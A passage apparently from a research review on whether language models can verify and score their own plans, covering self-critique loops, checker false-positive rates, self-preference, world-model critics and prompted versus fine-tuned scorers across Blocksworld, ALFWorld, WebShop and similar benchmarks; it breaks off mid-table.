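Stechly and colleagues' totals for Blocksworld are inconsistent, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The large differences show that the false-positive rate depends heavily on where the invalid plans come from. The rate was zero for random plans and 38% (17 of 45) for GPT-4's own invalid plans. A correct rejection also didn't mean that GPT-4 had found the fault. Of the 40 plans of its own that contained an impossible step, GPT-4 rejected 25, but it never correctly named that step's unmet preconditions.

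A checker with these rates could produce the 2023 result. Suppose each new plan has a 40% chance of being valid, and the checker approves 96% of valid plans and 38% of invalid ones. Nearly every loop then ends in an approval, and 63% of the approved plans are valid, close to the 59% that Valmeekam and colleagues observed. The checker has approved almost all of the invalid final plans, even though it rejects most of the invalid plans it checks.

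Results on ordinary reasoning were similar. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. When the experimenters used the known answers to stop a model from revising a correct one, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% instead. The drop therefore came from the models' failure to recognise correct answers. Its size also depended on the wording of the review prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo, one prompt lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in the first round and another by only half a point.

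*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero. Its evidence covers four models and six datasets, without error bars. The earlier study had already found that self-correction made results worse for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, with a prompt that said the answer might be right or wrong. By 2024 there was good evidence that simply asking a model to review its answer did not help, but much less evidence about what a better procedure could do.

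### The reply: checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, kept the loop and changed how the model checks. The critique prompt contains the formal rules and tells the model to do three things for every action in turn:

1. Copy the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Decide whether they hold in the current state.
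3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The model then labels the plan correct, wrong, or short of the goal. If it finds a fault, the plan and the critique go into the prompt for the next attempt, up to ten times. In one version, the model checks each plan five times and takes the majority verdict. VAL grades only the final plans.

The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 16 solved examples in the planning prompt. Besides Blocksworld, the problems came from Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid, where a robot crosses rooms with locked doors.

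| Problems | First plan | After self-critique | With VAL as the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

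Self-critique achieved 95% of the possible gain in ordinary Logistics but only 30% in the hard version of Mini-Grid, where the improvement is within the margin of error. Using five votes raised the result in the first row to 89.3%.

The success rates allow a rough estimate of the checker's accuracy. If every attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and the checker always approves valid plans, Gemini's rise from 49.8% to 85.5% implies that it approved about 17% of invalid plans. GPT-4o's rise from 42.8% to 64.2% on the same problems implies that it approved about 42%. The estimate does not account for differences in difficulty or any benefit from the written critique, but it shows that a checker can be inaccurate and still produce a gain of 21 points.

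Most of the improvement came from the instructions in the checking prompt. Bohnet and colleagues removed them piece by piece on 1,000 validation problems with three to seven blocks, where about 56% of first plans were valid. The full prompt raised success to 79.5%. Without the rules it was 74.4%, and without the rules or the three steps it was 64.0%. A prompt that asked only for a reasoned verdict reached 57.5%, barely better than no checking. It also used 3.4 calls per problem instead of 6.1. Since a plan and its check already take two calls, the model must have been approving most plans early. Valmeekam and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 with a prompt that stated the rules but did not make GPT-4 write out each state.

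False positives remained the most common error, and false negatives were very rare. How well the procedure works also depends on the model's ability. Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, improved a little in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld.

### Checking without producing

The loops above combine checking with rewriting. Other experiments give a model a finished plan and record only whether it judges the plan valid, but their results mean little unless the reader knows how the invalid plans were made.

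In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) showed 50 Blocksworld plans to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Even with its reasoning mode switched off, it judged 47 or 48 correctly, depending on the prompt. The same model solved only 3 of 50 problems in a single answer, or 23 with reasoning. This gap may overstate how much better the model is at checking plans than producing them, because all the invalid plans were random, and GPT-4 had rejected every random plan two years earlier.

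Another result from the same study suggests that Qwen was not working through the plans step by step. Without reasoning, it correctly predicted the result of a single action at most 32 times out of 50. A model that predicts one action correctly 64% of the time would get six in a row right only 7% of the time, so Qwen is unlikely to have judged 48 of 50 plans correctly this way. It probably recognized the random plans by how they looked, which is of little use for choosing among plans that the model itself wrote to look sensible.

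Reasoning models have raised the scores considerably. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on plan-checking problems from PlanBench, a standard collection of formal planning tasks. GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, judged 99.6% of the plans correctly, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors were rejections of valid plans. It rejected 32% of the valid plans and approved only about 3% of the invalid ones, the reverse of GPT-4's pattern in 2023. The paper doesn't describe how the invalid plans were made, so the 99.6% may not carry over to invalid plans that are almost correct.

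Among open models released in 2026, size and reasoning strongly affect how well a model validates plans. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on ACPBench-Hard, which covers 13 planning domains with eight types of question. Qwen3.5-27B answered 93.1% of the plan-validation questions correctly when it reasoned first. The average was 45.5% across all models and settings, including a model with under one billion parameters, and about 71% when the questions required only a yes or no.

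The same benchmark also compares producing answers with checking them. The models answered 15.5% of the questions correctly when they had to find the actions that were possible in a given state, and about 82% when the corresponding questions were yes-or-no. Guessing explains part of the difference, since random answers would score 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on open ones, but 82% is well above 50%.

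Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found information in the models that their verdicts did not reflect. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from the models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. In 32% of all cases, the probe was right and the verdict was wrong. The probe is a small trained estimator, so here training on outcomes improved scoring without adding any knowledge of the rules.

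The strongest models now make too few mistakes on these small puzzles for plan selection to help much. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without any help, produced valid plans for 97% of the PlanBench problems it was given. Even a perfect checker could therefore add only three percentage points. Testing whether such models recognise their own bad plans requires harder problems, where they still produce them.

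### An agent that judges its own progress

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller current model, still fails on longer Blocksworld problems. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave it up to three minutes for each of 102 problems. In the direct condition, the model wrote a complete plan and, if a validator rejected it, started again without being told why. In the agentic condition, the model took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the actual state after each action, and could return to the start when it judged that it was not making progress.

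The direct method solved 65 problems (63.7%). The agent solved 68 (66.7%) but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each problem was run only once, so the three-problem lead could be due to chance. The simulator tracked the state, but the model still had to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal. Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to this, since the simulator confirmed that an action was possible but not that it was useful.

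The agent's clearest errors of judgement came on six problems that it declared unsolvable. The direct method solved four of them, which is more than the agent's overall lead. But both conditions had an outside validator for finished plans, so the direct method was in effect repeated sampling with a perfect checker. Stechly and colleagues had found this to be a strong baseline, and the agent's three-point lead does not measure how much self-assessment helps compared with having no checker. The agent also had less time for fresh attempts because it spent its three minutes on single steps.

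### What is different about a model's own plans?

A model's invalid plans are a biased sample of all invalid plans, because they contain errors the model missed while writing them. The model may catch a chance slip when it checks the plan. But if the error came from a misunderstanding, the model can repeat it while checking and accept the plan, even when the prompt states the correct rule.

Hamm and Ajanovic found a likely example in Blocksworld, where "pick up" applies to a block on the table and "unstack" to a block on another block. Qwen3-14B kept confusing the two actions, although its prompt explained the rules. A model with this confusion will write "pick up the red block" when the red block sits on the blue one, and will miss the error when it checks the plan. Adding one worked example of the difference to the prompt raised the number of valid next actions from 23 to 40 out of 50 without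 reasoning, and from 43 to all 50 with reasoning. Hamm and Ajanovic did not test whether the example also improved Qwen's checking.

The false-positive rate is then a mixture:

$$f=m\,f_{\text{shared}}+(1-m)\,f_{\text{other}}$$

Here *m* is the share of invalid plans that rest on a misunderstanding the planner and checker share, and the two rates on the right are how often the checker approves these plans and other invalid plans. Suppose that half of all plans are valid, *m* is 20%, and the checker approves 95% of valid plans, 95% of plans with the shared misunderstanding and 20% of other invalid plans. Then *f* is 35% and the precision is 73%. Taking the majority of many votes would remove the random errors but raise precision to at most 83%, because the misunderstanding affects every vote. A checker without the misunderstanding would have a precision of 83% with one vote and approach 100%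 with more.

The voting experiment by Bohnet and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from random error and how much from errors that repeat across checks. On problems with three to five blocks, a single self-check ended 6.0 points below VAL. Five votes recovered 3.8 of those points, which suggests that most of the loss came from random error. The remaining 2.2 points, which are within the margin of error, are a rough upper limit on the loss from repeated errors. On problems with up to seven blocks, a single check ended 13 points below VAL and voting recovered about five, so repeated errors may matter more in harder problems.

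*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found no benefit from having a second call to the same model review each action before the agent took it. This critic read the same history as the agent. An impossible action ended 67% of runs without the critic and 66% with it. Success did not rise for any of the four models, all of them older ones without trained reasoning, such as GPT-4o. The agents could have queried the true state of the world but seldom did, and the critic could not query it at all, so the critic had no information that might have exposed the agent's mistake. A critic from another model family might have failed for the same reason, so the result does not show whether shared misunderstandings caused the failure.

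The same models correctly identified a task as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440. For an agent choosing among its own plans, an unsolvable task means that every plan is bad and it should choose none of them.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often recover from errors inserted into their mathematical reasoning, which shows that they can notice and repair a fault. But inserted errors may be easier to spot because the model did not make them. The models' own planning errors are not always subtle. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) found that 58.3% of the invalid plans they examined broke the rules by the first action. Rejecting those plans requires almost no simulation, so approving one suggests that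 the checker misread a rule or was careless, more than that it lost track of the plan.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text more highly because the model wrote it or because it resembles the model's own writing. Unlike a shared blind spot, which raises the scores of only the plans that contain the misunderstanding, self-preference raises the scores of good and bad plans alike.

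GPT-4's verdicts in the study by Stechly and colleagues show some of this pattern. It approved 96% of its own valid plans and 78% of the other valid ones, a difference too large to be chance. Among plans with an impossible step, it approved 38% of its own and 30% of the others, a difference that could be chance. The prompts presented every plan as the user's, so GPT-4 could not have favoured plans because they were labelled as its own. But its own valid plans came from problems it had managed to solve, which were probably also easier to check. Either easier problems or greater leniency towards its own work could explain the figures.

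If a model wrote all the candidate plans it is scoring, self-preference may raise every score by the same amount, which changes the choice only if the agent uses a fixed threshold. Self-preference distorts the choice when the agent compares its own plan with another model's. If the model makes the same mistakes in scoring as in planning, it ranks some bad plans above good ones even when it wrote all the candidates.

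Two experiments would separate these effects. The first shows a model the same plan twice and changes only the stated author. Any difference in the score is then a preference for the label. The second has models A and B each check both models' invalid plans:

$$D=\frac{f_{AA}+f_{BB}}{2}-\frac{f_{AB}+f_{BA}}{2}$$

Here *f*ₐᵦ, for example, is the share of B's invalid plans that A approves. If A is lenient in general, or B's mistakes are hard to see, the effect cancels out. A positive *D* means that models miss their own errors more often than each other's. None of the planning experiments described here takes either form, so the size of both effects in planning is still unknown.

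*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) partly addresses this question by testing an outside critic. Gemini 3 Pro criticised plans for tasks that require software tools, and the models that had written the plans then revised them. When carried out, the revised plans beat the originals by 3.4 to 5.5 points on one set of tasks and by 0.03 to 0.07 in average reward on another. The planners were not tested as critics of their own plans, so the gain could come from a second attempt, or from a critic that was stronger than the planners or just different from them. The critic was also told not to leak hidden information, which suggests that it could see more than the planners.

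Using a different model to check a plan does not guarantee independent errors, either. Iyengar's eight judges made overlapping mistakes. If two models have learned the same misconception, the second will approve the first one's mistake as readily as its own.

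## What goes wrong when the scorer does not know the environment?

In Blocksworld, the prompt contains everything needed to judge a plan, so a wrong judgment comes from bad reasoning. In a kitchen or a web shop, a scorer can reason well and still pick the wrong plan because it lacks a fact about the environment. The amount of damage and the way to fix it depend on which fact is missing.

### Five kinds of missing fact

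Whether an action is possible can depend on the state of the room. A plan that leaves out "open the cabinet" works only if the cabinet is already open. Similar errors explained many of the misjudged database queries in the tree-search study by Chen and colleagues, where CodeLlama-13B often preferred a query that could not run.

A scorer can also misjudge what an action changes. If a task requires a clean plate, a plan that leaves out washing it will fail, even though washing may produce only a short confirmation. Opening a cabinet can produce a long list of objects without changing the chance of success. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that found a mug it was supposed to heat and put it in the cabinet cold. On tasks that required heating, cooling or cleaning an object, agents with the same training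 put it away before doing so in 41% of the runs in which they picked it up. These are mistakes in acting, but a scorer that overlooks what heating, cooling or cleaning changes would approve them.

A plan that guesses where a plate is can fail because neither the planner nor the scorer knows its location. *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent told to water the plants. Going to the living room and going to the balcony are both sensible, and the scorer would have to know this particular home to tell which one has the flowerpot.

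What earns reward, and how large the penalty is for each step, can change the ranking of plans even when the scorer predicts every event correctly. The searching plan takes eight steps on average. If success earns 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per step, the plan is worth 0.2. If the penalty is 0.15, it is worth −0.2, and the agent should do nothing. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal when agents repeated each of 134 ALFWorld tasks for up to 300 steps. A plain agent solved every task at least once, while an agent that searched ahead solved only 91.8%. But the searching agent earned about twice the total reward, 10.42 against 5.00, so which agent is better depends on whether one success per task is enough.

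A scorer needs to know which steps can be undone. An ALFWorld agent that puts a dirty plate in the cabinet can take it out again and wash it, so a scorer that treats the mistake as final scores it too low. In ScienceWorld, however, the command "focus on" commits the agent to an object. In one task, the agent must focus on a non-living thing and move it into a box. Focusing on air doesn't end the run, but the agent cannot move air into a box. Gao and colleagues played 24 continuations from that point and none succeeded, compared with 19 of 24 after the agent went to the hallway instead. Their three trained critics scored focusing on air between 0.03 and 0.34 and going to the hallway between 0.54 and 0.80.

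Stating the fact in the prompt is not always enough. The ScienceWorld agents' instructions included the rule that focusing is irreversible, but agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still focused too early in 28.7% of their runs on tasks with prerequisites.

### Missing facts and noise

Repeated sampling reduces random variation in a score, but it cannot supply a missing fact. Missing information can also cause variation that looks like noise. If a model has no information about where the flowerpot is, it might score the living room higher in half its samples and the balcony higher in the rest. More samples would then measure the model's uncertainty accurately but would not help it choose a room.

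COREN, the system that Lee and colleagues built for VirtualHome, tests whether consistency checks can do better than repetition. Gemini 1.0 Pro scores the actions in recorded runs, and a small policy with 117 million parameters then learns from those scores. COREN checks the scores in three ways:

- It uses several different prompts and takes the most common score.
- It asks questions about the scene, such as which objects matter for the task, and discards scores from prompts that lead to wrong answers.
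- It asks whether the highest-rated actions would together complete the task, and discards their scores if the answer is no.

Each check produces its own score for every action. A small network then learns how to weight the three scores so that their total over a run matches the recorded outcome:

$$L=\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r_t-\alpha f\right)^2$$

Here *r̂*ₜ is the weighted score at step *t*, *f* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The table shows how often the resulting policies completed tasks when the instructions were detailed.

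| How COREN or its rival combined the scores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One prompt, repeated samples, majority vote | 43.2% |
| Several prompts, majority vote | 47.2% |
| Vote after the scene questions | 52.0% |
| Vote after the check on the whole task | 45.6% |
| All three checks, majority vote | 60.8% |
| All three checks, weights fitted to outcomes | 66.4% |

The checks helped much more than repetition, and real outcomes added another 5.6 points. But the most useful single check included correct answers to its questions, so it added facts about the scene as well as removing noise. The checks also depended on a capable scorer. With LLaMA3-8B in place of Gemini, the full method reached only 12.0%.

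Lee and colleagues then moved important objects, relabelled the recorded outcomes to match, and refitted only the weights. COREN completed 60.0% of tasks, down 6.4 points, and the repeated vote completed 35.4%, down 7.8 points. With vaguer instructions, COREN fell further than the vote. Most of COREN's lead therefore existed before the objects moved, and there is little sign that COREN learned the new locations from the relabelled outcomes. Refitting the weights also cannot correct an error that all three scores share, so if all three put the balcony at 1 and the living room at 0, no weighting can make the living room win.

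### Predicting what follows and valuing it

To score an action, a system has to predict what the action will lead to and then judge how good that situation is. Most scorers do both at once, so when a score is wrong, it is hard to tell which part failed. Gao and colleagues used a separate model for each step. A world model predicts the next observation, and a critic estimates the chance of success from there. The critic is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy alongside the critic and limits how much each update can change the policy. The policy, critic and world model are all small add-ons to the same language model, Qwen3-4B.

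The first test used a partly trained agent on 274 ALFWorld games. At every step, the agent sampled four possible actions, and a selection rule chose one.

| Selection rule | Games won |
|---|---|
| Take the first sampled action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| Take an action that wins at once, otherwise vote | 59.5% |
| Critic values the next state, predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
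| Critic values the next state, predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic values the real next state | 70.4% |

For the last row, the experimenters tried each action in a copy of the game to get the real next state. In every row that uses the critic, it had learned from real outcomes, so the table shows how much of a trained critic's benefit survives when the next state is only predicted, not how trained valuing compares with prompted valuing. Using real next states gained 13.5 points over the majority vote. Predictions from the untrained world model, which had only general knowledge, kept about a third of that gain. After the model was trained on 48,000 transitions from the game, its predictions kept 70%.

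In a sample of 1,500 observations, 71% followed from what the agent had already seen, and the world model predicted 99.7% of these exactly. Another 20% revealed new objects, and it predicted only 26% of those exactly. In the remaining 9%, the game replied "Nothing happens". In the plate example, a model like this can predict the effect of washing the plate but can't reliably predict what a drawer contains.

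The trained model's guesses were still useful. It ranked a place that held the target object above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the untrained model. When the critic received the real observation with all newly revealed objects deleted, success fell to 59.1%. Deleting the objects may make every drawer look empty, whereas a prediction includes a likely guess at the contents.

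Most of the gap between 66.4% and 70.4% seems to come from the critic not knowing which actions had become possible, rather than from wrong predictions. The agent's prompt lists the actions available at each step, but the world model predicts only the observation, so the critic saw the old list alongside each prediction. In a further control, the critic saw the real observation with the old list, and success was 65.3%, no better than with the predicted observation.

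### How 57% accuracy can produce a large gain

Gao and colleagues also measured the critic's pairwise accuracy. They picked states at random, tried different actions there, and played three continuations after each action. In 195 pairs, the two actions had different success rates. When given the real next states, the critic ordered only 57% of these pairs correctly, an accuracy that seems too low to explain a gain of 13.5 points.

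The critic erred more often when it gave the two actions in a pair similar values. The median gap between the values was 0.008. The critic was right 53% of the time in the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps, and 71% of the time in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these pairs correctly.

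Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, but success depends on how much each choice matters. Suppose two actions differ in their chance of success by *d*, and the critic picks the better one with probability *a*. Its average gain over a coin flip is

$$\frac{d\,(2a-1)}{2}$$

Suppose the actions differ by 0.01 in 90% of choices, where the critic is right 53% of the time, and by 0.3 in the other 10%, where it is right 90% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is only 57%, but it achieves 63% of the gain of a perfect critic because it is usually right when the difference is large.

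The test also understates the critic's accuracy, because three continuations give a very rough estimate of each action's chance of success. Two actions that each have a 50% chance of success will show different results in 69% of such tests, and no critic can do better than chance on those pairs.

Small gains then add up over a run. For a pass-or-fail reward, a standard identity gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{success})-P_{\text{old}}(\text{success})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_t A^{\text{old}}(h_t,a_t)\right]$$

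where *A* is the advantage of each chosen action under the old policy, and the average is over runs of the new one. Over 20 decisions, an average advantage of less than 0.7 percentage points per decision is enough for a gain of 13.5 points. A benchmark of isolated pairs can therefore make a scorer look nearly useless when it would help an agent that consults it at every step. It would help much less with a single choice between whole plans.

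The benefit shrinks as the agent improves. Gao and colleagues repeated the selection test with nine stronger agents, which won between 64% and 91% of games alone. Choosing by predicted next states added between 2.3 and 12.1 points, and choosing by real next states added between 3.9 and 15. Majority voting never added more than 0.1 points.

### Training on the comparisons

If the critic's choices contain information, an agent should be able to learn from them. Gao and colleagues had the agent play 500 new games and recorded the action that the world model and critic selected at each of 8,042 decisions. One round of training on these actions, with no reward from the game, raised the agent's own success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same training on majority-vote choices left it at 56.9%, because voting reinforced what the agent already tended to do and added no information about the consequences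 of its actions.

The full method, WM-PPO, does this throughout training. The comparisons push the policy towards the preferred actions, and the average value of the four predicted states gives the critic an extra target. To check which comparisons to trust, the agent replays some runs up to a random step, tries a different action, and plays on to the end. Comparisons with large value gaps then get more weight if similar gaps have recently predicted the better outcome.

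| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a similar number of steps | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with more steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| WM-PPO without the critic's extra target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Same, but the world model stops learning | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Same, but a network scores actions directly, without predictions | 84.4% | 46.1% |

WM-PPO clearly outperformed PPO at this stage of training, although it used about three times as many GPU-hours. Prediction may not have to be a separate step, since scoring actions directly came within 1.1 points of the matching variant on ScienceWorld, and results varied by several points between training runs. The world model's continued learning may matter mainly early on. With longer training on ALFWorld, the version with a fixed world model reached 93.4%, compared with 88.7% for WM-PPO, although only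 one run tested this.

### Putting learned facts into the prompt

Holt and colleagues give the scorer missing facts through its prompt instead of retraining it. After each attempt, GPT-4o reads the record and extracts short statements such as "(1,0) is a hole". A filter replays the attempt and keeps a statement only if it improves the model's predictions. GPT-4o then uses the facts to propose actions, predict their results and estimate the value of the resulting states. The agent searches up to three steps ahead.

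One test is a four-by-four frozen lake in which most squares are holes. The agent sees only the square it is standing on and learns where a hole is by falling in. In one printed example, it fell into a different hole on each of its first four attempts, then reached the goal on the fifth in six steps, the minimum possible. A plain agent with no memory between attempts kept falling into the same holes and failed all 83 of its attempts.

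The comparisons come close to testing facts and search separately. The figures are total reward over 300 steps.

| Agent | Frozen lake | ALFWorld task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts, no search | −265.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Search without facts (Tree of Thoughts) | −56.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Facts without search | 20.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| Facts and search | 31.8 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

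On the lake task, facts about the environment made the decisive difference. In a separate test on the same task, deepening Tree of Thoughts from one step to five used almost ten times as many tokens per action and barely changed its poor score. If a model has no information about where the holes are, simulating more steps only adds predictions that lack the same information.

The ALFWorld results are less consistent. On two of the three tasks, facts without search did worse than the plain agent, but over all 134 tasks they raised the average total from 5.00 to 8.53. Adding search raised it to 10.42, but it also led to the unsolved tasks already mentioned and used about 23 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

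These experiments make locations easier to learn than in ordinary use, because the agent repeats a task in the same layout. Once it has found the plate in the second drawer, a plan that goes straight there has a value of 1. In a newly arranged kitchen, knowing this would be useless or misleading. The same facts go into the prompts for proposing, predicting and valuing, so the results don't show how much the value estimates improved.

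The evidence for the filter has a similar gap. Holt and colleagues audited it with false statements about a hole, such as that the square was safe, and it rejected them. But the audit compared predictions with the recorded outcome, which is a stricter test than the one the agent used.

### Revising scores after acting

In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) update the scorer during the task. Their household robot samples several actions, scores each from 0 to 100, and carries out the best. A second evaluator then judges the result. When the robot leaves a room or keeps failing, this evaluator also reassesses earlier actions in light of what happened later. For example, putting a small object in the easiest compartment may look like a success until it turns out to block the only space for a larger one. The revised judgements become training data for both the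 first scorer and the model that proposes actions.

All three models start as copies of one vision-language model, fine-tuned on a small set of example runs. The scorer therefore has some training beyond prompting, but at the start none of it comes from the particular scene.

| Variant | Household tasks completed | Objects fitted in a cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring before acting, no learning afterwards | 10.4% | 44.5% |
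| Scoring only | 12.5% | 45.2% |
| Learning only | 11.5% | 53.5% |
| Scoring, but only the scorer learns | 22.2% | not reported |
| Scoring, but only the action model learns | 12.2% | not reported |
| Full method | 33.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing among proposals by their initial scores barely improved results in either environment. Training only the scorer on observed outcomes raised success on household tasks from 12.5% to 22.2%. Training only the action model didn't help, possibly because the unchanged scorer kept rejecting its better proposals.

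Hindsight also mattered. When both models learned from judgements made right after each action, success was 15.6%, less than half the full method's rate, and the training overhead was about four times as large. An immediate judgement can reflect a failed placement, but not that a successful placement has blocked a later one.

Tripling the method's initial training data lowered its success rate from 33.6% to 20.7%, even though the extra data improved the version with no scoring or learning. The labels also come from a language model, so the method can correct a wrong prediction about the room more easily than a mistake about what the task requires.

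### Checked stages in place of a language-model judge

When a developer knows what progress looks like, a program can check for it. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 15 data-science competitions from Kaggle. An agent has 61 tools for tasks such as loading data, cleaning it and fitting models, and a complete solution takes 20 or more tool calls.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), one of the methods tested, has a language model score each partial solution and uses the scores to decide which branch to extend. It has access to the real output of every tool, but its scores still became inconsistent as the record grew longer, and the search came to favour failed branches over successful ones.

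Chittepu and colleagues replaced the scores with rewards for ten stages, from loading the training data to writing a valid submission. A program inspects the results to determine each reward. For example, the agent earns the reward for cleaning the data only if no values are missing, and the reward for fitting a model rises with the model's measured accuracy. A second method also splits the task into subtasks and shows the agent only the tools it needs for each one.

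Both methods did better than LATS and an agent that didn't search. With GPT-4o, the method with subtasks placed 9.93 percentile points above LATS on the competition leaderboards, taking the median across competitions. Part of that gain may come from the shorter tool lists, so it may overstate the effect of the checked rewards alone.

These rewards work because the developers wrote their knowledge of the task into them, but this also limits which solutions can earn credit. The third stage requires the agent to combine the training and test data before cleaning them, and a stage counts only once all earlier stages are complete. An agent that cleaned the two sets separately could still produce a good submission, but it would earn nothing after the second stage.

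## Which ranks better when the two are compared on the same candidates?

Few tasks have stages that a program can check, so a developer usually has to choose between prompting a language model to score plans and training a value estimator. Comparing finished agents rarely shows which scorer is better, because the agents also differ in their planners, prompts and budgets. A better test is to give both scorers the same candidates and measure which one picks better.

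### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If one system's planner writes five plans that all work and another's writes five that all fail, the first system will win even if it chooses at random. Researchers can easily hold the candidates fixed for complete plans and finished runs, because these can be stored and scored again. Holding them fixed is harder when a scorer chooses each next action. Once two scorers disagree, their agents are in different situations and receive different candidates. A researcher can either have both scorers rate the same stored states or run each agent many times and compare success rates.

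Both scorers should also read the same material, so that their knowledge differs only in what the trained one has learned from past outcomes. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts agreed with human annotators' on 80.83% of 720 samples when it had no reference answers. Providing them raised agreement by 11 points, to 92.22%.

Both methods should also use the same number of samples, because comparing an average of five verdicts from the prompted model with a single score from a trained estimator would give the prompted model an unfair advantage.

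The cost of scoring *n* tasks has a fixed part and a running part:

$$C(n)=F+cn$$

*F* is the cost of collecting labelled runs and training on them, and *c* is the cost of scoring one task. Suppose a trained scorer costs $600 to build and 1 cent per task, while a prompted one costs nothing to build and 7 cents per task. The trained scorer becomes cheaper only after 10,000 tasks. Papers often report *c* but not *F*.

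Which models to compare depends on the purpose. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version isolates the effect of training. A developer deciding between a small trained critic and a large prompted one needs to compare those two models, even though they also differ in size and reasoning ability.

### Prospector

*Prospector* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of scorer on ALFWorld and WebShop. A large language model, the actor, attempts each task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. In WebShop, each attempt stops just before the purchase. A critic reads each attempt and predicts its reward as "success" or "fail" in ALFWorld, and as "low", "middle" or "high" in WebShop. The critic repeats the prediction and averages the results, so two predictions of "success" and one of "fail" give 0.67. The agent keeps the attempt with the highest average.

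The prompted critics were two OpenAI models from 2022, which received two example runs with their outcomes. The trained critics were seven open models with three to seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 3,000 runs in ALFWorld and 12,000 in WebShop. The table shows how often some of them predicted the right word.

| Critic | ALFWorld (two outcomes) | WebShop (three reward levels) |
|---|---|---|
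| text-davinci-003, prompted | 95.5% | 42.2% |
| text-davinci-002, prompted | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Bloom (7.1B), the weakest fine-tuned critic | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned | 94.8% | 76.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (3B), the best fine-tuned critic | 98.5% | 78.0% |

In ALFWorld, prompted critics did about as well as fine-tuned ones. If the test used one run for each of the 134 unfamiliar tasks, as most of the percentages suggest, the best fine-tuned critic made two fewer mistakes than the best prompted one. Four of the seven fine-tuned critics did worse than text-davinci-002. A finished ALFWorld run shows, for example, whether the agent found the plate, washed it and put it in the cabinet, so a careful reader can judge it with little experience of the game.

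In WebShop, the fine-tuned critics were 20 to 36 points more accurate than the prompted ones, which did not score far above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common levels. A critic trained on 12,000 graded runs can learn which of WebShop's hidden attributes tend to count, but it can learn little of this from two examples in a prompt. Those two examples also showed only a high reward and a low one, with nothing in the middle. Adding a third example lowered accuracy to 42.4% for text-davinci-002 and 36.2% for text-davinci-003.

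The fine-tuned critics didn't need all 12,000 runs. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 70.0% with 3,000 and 76.2% with 9,000, and the last 3,000 added nothing.

The advantage was much smaller when the critics had to choose what to buy. Every row of the next table uses the same actor, text-davinci-002, with a prompt that makes it assess its own progress before acting. In all rows but the first, the agent chose from eight trajectories for each of 500 instructions.

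| Selection rule | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 39.8% | 66.5 |
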